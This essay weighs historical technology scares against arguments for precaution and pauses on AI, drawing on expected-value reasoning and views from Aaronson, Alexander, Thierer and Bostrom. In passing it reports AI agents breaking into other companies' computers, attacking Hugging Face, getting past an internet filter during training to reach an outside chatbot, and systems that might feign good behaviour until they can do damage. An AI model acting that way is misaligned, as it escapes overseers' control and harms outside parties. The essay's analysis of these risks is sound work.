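- People will use AI to do harm. The forecasting study's median expert expects reported American losses from cybercrime to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The total was nearly $21 billion in 2025, though AI did not cause all of that.
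- AI systems will act against their developers' instructions. They already have, in 2026 and before.
- A few companies or governments will use AI to gain excessive power. There is historical evidence about how people seize power, but little about what advanced AI would add.
- AI research will accelerate itself. The evidence is indirect, and specialists disagree about it.
- People will permanently lose control of AI, and everyone may die. Nobody has observed anything close to this. Chan and colleagues mention extinction only as a possible outcome "at the extreme".

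Survey results can mislead when one word, such as "catastrophic", covers different claims. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. The experts thought 18 of the risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. The survey counted either a financial loss above $100 billion or more than a million deaths as catastrophic. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold was the death of 10% of humanity, or more than 800 million people, and its median expert gave that a chance of 1% or less by 2030. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures describe what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

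Each further claim needs the earlier ones to be true, so its probability must be lower. Suppose there is a 60% chance that companies build AI far more capable than people this century, a 30% chance that people then lose control of it for good, and a 20% chance that this kills everyone. The chance of extinction by this route is

0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3.6%.

Somebody who accepts the first two figures but puts the last at 80% gets 14.4%. The two people agree about everything researchers can currently test and disagree about a stage nobody has seen. More evidence of disobedient agents would raise both estimates without bringing them closer together.

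Moschella lists twelve separate fears, from job losses to machines taking over. He argues that each is less frightening when considered alone, and he gives plausible remedies for several. But he dismisses the last, the fear that AI will turn against people, mainly as science fiction. Films about rebellious computers are not evidence that AI will stay under control, just as the plot of *Prey* was not evidence that grey goo would happen.

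### Whether AI is a special case

People who warn about AI often answer the historical comparison by saying that AI is different because it could become more intelligent than its makers, copy itself and work around their safeguards. Sceptics can reply that the opponents of every technology thought it was a special case. Opponents of nuclear power said that no other industry produced poisons lasting thousands of years. Critics of GM crops said that no other pollutant could reproduce. Bill Joy thought self-copying machines were more dangerous than any bomb.

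This reply is right that a claim to be special is very weak evidence on its own. People make it about both real hazards and false alarms, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. All those descriptions were also accurate, since nuclear waste does last for thousands of years and pollen does spread genes. Where the opponents went wrong, they did so by inferring a large harm from an unusual feature.

A difference between AI and an earlier technology should count only if it removes the reason the earlier fear failed. The fear of eating GM food failed because the food was safe and tests could show it. An AI system that performs well in a test may behave differently once it has more freedom or ability, so passing the test is less reassuring. The fear of grey goo lost much of its force when Drexler saw that nobody had a reason to build a machine that could survive in the wild. AI companies, by contrast,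 are openly trying to build systems that can do their research. According to Chan and colleagues, these companies are spending a larger share of American national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

The worst fears about nuclear power did not come true partly because engineers had already built barriers that kept most meltdowns from killing many people. This reason is harder to dismiss in the case of AI, because developers and governments may also add barriers that work. Unlike a reactor, an AI system might look for ways around a barrier, but people can also watch its behaviour and change it in ways that they cannot change the physics of uranium.

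The more researchers studied GM food, the less reason they found to fear eating it, whereas closer study of AI agents has so far strengthened the case for worrying about control. Chan and colleagues note that recent systems have become harder to oversee. That could change if developers find better methods of control.

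## Whether past overreactions count against precaution on AI

Someone who thinks the warnings about AI are probably false may still have good reason to act on them. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. A government can also be right about a danger and respond in a way that makes things worse. Past overreactions therefore matter for AI policy only if they change our view of how likely the harm is, how large it would be, how much of it a policy would prevent, or what drawbacks the policy would have.

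### A rule for acting on a doubtful warning

Acting is worthwhile if

probability of harm × size of harm × share that acting would avert > cost of acting.

Suppose a government wants to release a foreign beetle that eats a troublesome weed, which would be worth £60 million a year to farmers. Ecologists think there is a 5% chance that the beetle will also attack wheat. That would do £10 billion of damage, because nobody can recall a beetle that is breeding in the wild. A year of greenhouse trials would reveal the problem four times in five, and the main cost would be a year's lost weed control. On average the trials would avert

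0.05 × £10 billion × 0.8 = £400 million,

which is nearly seven times what they cost. Yet there is a 95% chance that the beetle is harmless and farmers will complain about a wasted year.

Suppose instead that the beetle dies every winter, so the government could limit the loss to £100 million by releasing no more. The same trials would then avert an expected loss of only £4 million, so the government should release the beetle without them and watch the wheat for damage. The fear is equally likely to be true in both versions, but the harm is a hundred times larger in the first because nobody can stop it once it starts.

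Even then, a permanent ban would be a mistake. It would avert an expected loss of £500 million but cost £60 million every year, so within nine years it would cost more than it saved.

People who are right about a hazard often misjudge how much of the harm their response would prevent. When Germany phased out nuclear power, for example, the extra coal smoke probably killed more people than the closures saved.

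The rule is harder to apply to extinction. American agencies will spend about $10 million to prevent one death. At that price, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. A policy with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction would then be worth $800 billion. Nobody should take this result literally, because such sums can justify almost anything and the $10 million figure comes from decisions about small risks to a few people. But it does show that calling extinction unlikely isn't enough to reject an expensive policy. A sceptic also has to argue that the policy would barely reduce the risk or would create risks of its own.

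### The certainty of anti-nuclear activists

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, used the history of nuclear power in *Should GPT exist?* (2023) to answer people who wanted to shut down language models. He wrote that he had never read of an anti-nuclear activist of the 1970s or 1980s who had any doubts. The activists thought they were saving the world from meltdowns, weapons and poisoned water. He argued that they made reactors ever more expensive, which forced countries to burn more fossil fuel and helped cause the climate crisis.

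This history is too simple, because American utilities stopped ordering reactors mostly for financial reasons. But activists did stop some plants, and a few clear cases are enough reason to be wary of certainty.

Aaronson was mainly defending the chatbots of early 2023. As far as he knew, ChatGPT had killed nobody, and he asked why people should fear it more than cars or power saws. He also worried that if safety advocates called every rude reply a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening to them. Since then, families have sued OpenAI over suicides they blame on ChatGPT, and the company's agents have broken into other companies' computers. Aaronson ended by advising people to hold their fire "until we learn more", so his argument allows a different conclusion now.

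He did not dismiss the risk of extinction, and he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky and his allies deserved credit for making people take it seriously. He also said he might accept up to a 2% chance of an existential catastrophe if humanity could learn the answers to all its greatest questions. The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so someone who accepted both that estimate and his limit would have to oppose the gamble. One of his readers made the same objection, using a figure of 30%.

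Aaronson also admitted that if global warming turned out to prevent an ice age, the anti-nuclear activists would have saved civilisation by accident. For this reason he declined to endorse anyone's detailed forecast about AI, hopeful or grim. His argument counts equally against people who are sure that AI must be stopped and people who are sure that it is safe. It has little force against precaution in general, which doesn't require certainty, as with the beetle trials, which are worth doing at a probability of 5%.

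### Betting everything

The blogger Scott Alexander agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power but thought extinction was a different matter. He first defended taking an "inside view", or judging a project by its own details instead of by the record of similar projects. He argued that nobody would have let Osama bin Laden run a laboratory for making superviruses just because past fears of science were exaggerated. One relevant detail about AI is that a faulty system might pretend to work well until it could do enormous damage. But Alexander realised that opponents of any technology have some reason to call it a special case, so he added a second argument, about gambling.

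Suppose a gambler with $1,000 can bet on a coin at even odds and guesses right 75% of the time. If she stakes everything five times, she ends with $32,000 if she wins every bet and nothing otherwise. Her average result is about $7,600, but her chance of ruin is

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%.

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out which stake makes money grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, the best fraction to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, so a gambler with a 75% chance of winning should stake 0.75 − 0.25, or half of what she has. If she starts with $1,000, her average after five bets is about $3,050, which is less than if she stakes everything each time, but she always has something left to bet with. Her median result is about $2,530, compared with zero if she stakes everything.

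Alexander thought that science and technology were excellent bets and that society could survive losing some of them, as it did with leaded petrol and thalidomide. But a technology that could kill everyone puts the whole of civilisation at risk. If people tried ten technologies like AI, each with an even chance of disaster, their chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

That frightening figure comes from assuming even odds. If each technology had a 5% chance of ending in disaster, the chance of surviving all ten would be about 60%, and at 0.1% each it would be 99%. Kelly's formula can't be used to work out which odds are right. Taken literally, it would also rule out too much, because under it no one should ever stake everything unless a win is certain. Alexander accepted that even the first vaccination carried some minute risk of destroying the world, and he did not want people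 to give up on AI forever. So the case for treating AI differently from vaccination has to rest on evidence about how likely AI is to end in disaster.

The gambler also risks nothing by not betting, whereas a world without advanced AI still faces other dangers. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* quotes Alexander's estimates of about a 20% chance that AI will destroy the world and over a 50% chance that a world without it will end in death or severe decline within a century. AI Impacts replies that none of the dangers he lists comes close to that second figure, citing Toby Ord's estimate of about 1 in 30 for an existential catastrophe from biological threats over the next century. Alexander's two figures also cover different outcomes, since a society can recover from decline but not from extinction. He concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could help, which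 is compatible with Aaronson's warning about certainty.

### Lost benefits and rules that stay

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, is more concerned with the harm that precaution can do. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he argues that when regulators forbid a product until its maker proves it harmless, nobody sees the improvements that would have come from using it. He draws partly on J. Storrs Hall's book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, which claims that "regulation clobbered the learning curve" for nuclear power, nanotechnology and advanced aircraft.

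The learning curve describes how producers get better with practice. Suppose the cost of a reactor falls by 10% each time the number built doubles. The fourth reactor would cost 19% less than the first, and the sixty-fourth 47% less. A country that stops at four instead of building sixty-four loses sixty reactors and never finds out how cheap they could have become.

Building more of a technology does not always make it cheaper, as French reactor costs show. Nanotechnology is a poor example of overreaction because the fear of grey goo led to almost no binding rules.

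Thierer also complains that governments seldom revisit old rules. He cites a 2017 survey by Deloitte, a consulting firm, which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated and another 17% had been updated only once. An old rule may still be a good one, and these figures do not show that rules get stricter with time. Some have loosened, such as the European rules on gene-edited plants, though European scientists had to wait decades for that, which supports his complaint.

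Thierer accepts precaution against harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and would restrict autonomous weapons on those grounds. For most AI, he would rather let people sue and let regulators recall faulty products. That is sensible for a program that sorts job applications unfairly, because its victims can be compensated and the company can fix it. It would not help after a disaster that killed everyone. He also wants critics to prove that a risk is serious before governments act, a demand that suits familiar products better than a system unlike any built before.

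AI Impacts uses the history of nuclear power for almost the opposite purpose. In an essay, it imagines telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear plant started in the United States from then on would be finished until 2023. That person might assume that war or economic collapse was the cause. According to the essay, rules tightened until new reactors no longer made commercial sense, while the rest of the economy kept growing. The essay overstates the role of regulation, but it is right about the economy.

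AI Impacts infers that a long halt to AI would probably be just as undramatic, without the worldwide police state that some critics think it would require. Its evidence is that ordinary laws and social disapproval have mostly held back other technologies, including genetic modification of babies and deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines. Most of its examples lasted about fifty years, so they reveal little about a ban meant to last for centuries. One example also shows that countries can break a ban, since the Soviet Union kept making biological weapons after signing the treaty against them. AI software is easy to copy across borders, but training the most capable models takes huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers, which governments could watch.

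The essay judges a halt by whether society as a whole keeps going, a test by which the people who died from coal smoke hardly count. Still, Thierer and AI Impacts can both be right about the past. Governments may find it easier to restrict a technology than many people assume, and harder to lift the restrictions when the fear turns out to be mistaken.

### Bostrom's fear of a stampede

Nick Bostrom did much to spread concern about AI with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a 2023 podcast interview reported by The Daily Beast, he worried that the alarm might become "like a big wrecking ball". He thought people were still slightly less concerned than they should be, but he feared that concern would overshoot and the world would never develop advanced AI.

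Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute disagreed. In a reply reproduced in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, he called underreaction "hugely more likely, and hugely more costly". But he had also written that the institute's leaders would regard never building human-level AI as the worst catastrophe in history. Neither man wanted AI stopped forever, but they differed over which mistake society was more likely to make.

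By 2026 Bostrom had gone further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building AI far more capable than people to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If such an AI could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it with a probability *x* of immediately killing everyone would raise their life expectancy if

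(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on how much AI would lengthen people's lives, and would fall to 33% if the gain were only 20 years. The average can also mislead here, as with the gambler's $7,600. At a risk of 96%, everyone dies in 24 cases out of 25, but the very long lives in the remaining case keep the average up. Bostrom's later calculations allow for people who value distant years less, or who get less from each extra century.

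His choice of whom to count matters even more. The 2026 paper considers only people already alive. In 2003 Bostrom also counted future generations, and calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. When the journalist Steven Levy objected that extinction also means nobody else will be born, Bostrom answered that he was asking what would be best for the existing population, according to Futurism's *Man Behind Simulation Hypothesis Warns That Extinction of Humanity Is a Risk*. In a note he added to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that other important factors would affect which timeline was best overall.

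The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for speeding up AI in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. But Bostrom's model often recommends a delay, usually of less than ten years, if the starting risk is high and safety research is reducing it. The longest delays come when that research makes slow but real progress, because people need not wait long if it moves very fast and gain little by waiting if it hardly moves at all. Bostrom suggests developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before full use. He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

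### Borrowing tactics from the campaign against GM crops

A campaign can demand more caution than a risk warrants because the methods that win public support have little to do with the size of the risk. One researcher, who had joined several AI protests, studied the European movement against GM crops to see whether similar tactics could lead to a pause in AI development in the United States. The researcher surveyed six historians and concluded that a pause was unlikely soon, mainly because the AI protesters of 2023, unlike the anti-GM campaigners, had few allies in government.

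The study treats the movement against GM crops as a model of how to win. It calls concerns about AI more legitimate than those about GM crops, but only in passing, and does not examine whether the AI concerns are justified or whether a pause would be desirable.

Its main advice is to emphasise injustice, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise the public. That may be true, but the advice would be equally useful to people raising a false alarm. The anti-GM campaign won restrictions that outlasted the scientific case for them, and an AI movement that won in the same way might get a ban when the evidence supported a year of testing. Supporters of the advice could reply that a movement that relies on careful argument may get nothing, which could be much worse.

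### Temporary pauses and lasting bans

AI developers tried several pauses in 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding success, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

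Those pauses had little downside, but they did not solve the problem. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The company then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

A condition like that is better than a fixed date if somebody can tell whether the developers have met it. In this case OpenAI was the judge, and it loses money while it waits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who could see the evidence and publish their findings would make it harder for a company to restart too early and for a government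 to prolong a pause without a reason.

Temporary measures can become permanent. Germany's closure of eight reactors after Fukushima began as a three-month moratorium. The Philippine court that stopped Golden Rice asked for proof of safety without specifying what proof would be enough. A pause is temporary only if a safe technology could pass the test for ending it.

In the 1970s biologists took precautions with a new kind of research and relaxed them as evidence of safety accumulated. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. At a conference in Asilomar, California, the next year, scientists agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within a few years.

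David Brin (2023), a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts that this pause worked, but points out that the important researchers were all known and open about their work, and that they already had practical safety measures to discuss. He thought AI met none of these conditions. He was too pessimistic about whether the researchers are known, because only a few companies can train the most capable models. He was more nearly right about safety measures. The biologists could rely on sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria, but AI developers have nothing as dependable. It is also hard to write a condition that separates safe systems from dangerous ones.

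Competition makes one company's voluntary pause less useful. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, Semafor reported. If four companies were equally likely to build a dangerous system first, one that stopped for a year would avert at most a quarter of that year's risk, and less if the others hired its staff. If the company that stopped was the most careful, the pause could increase the danger.
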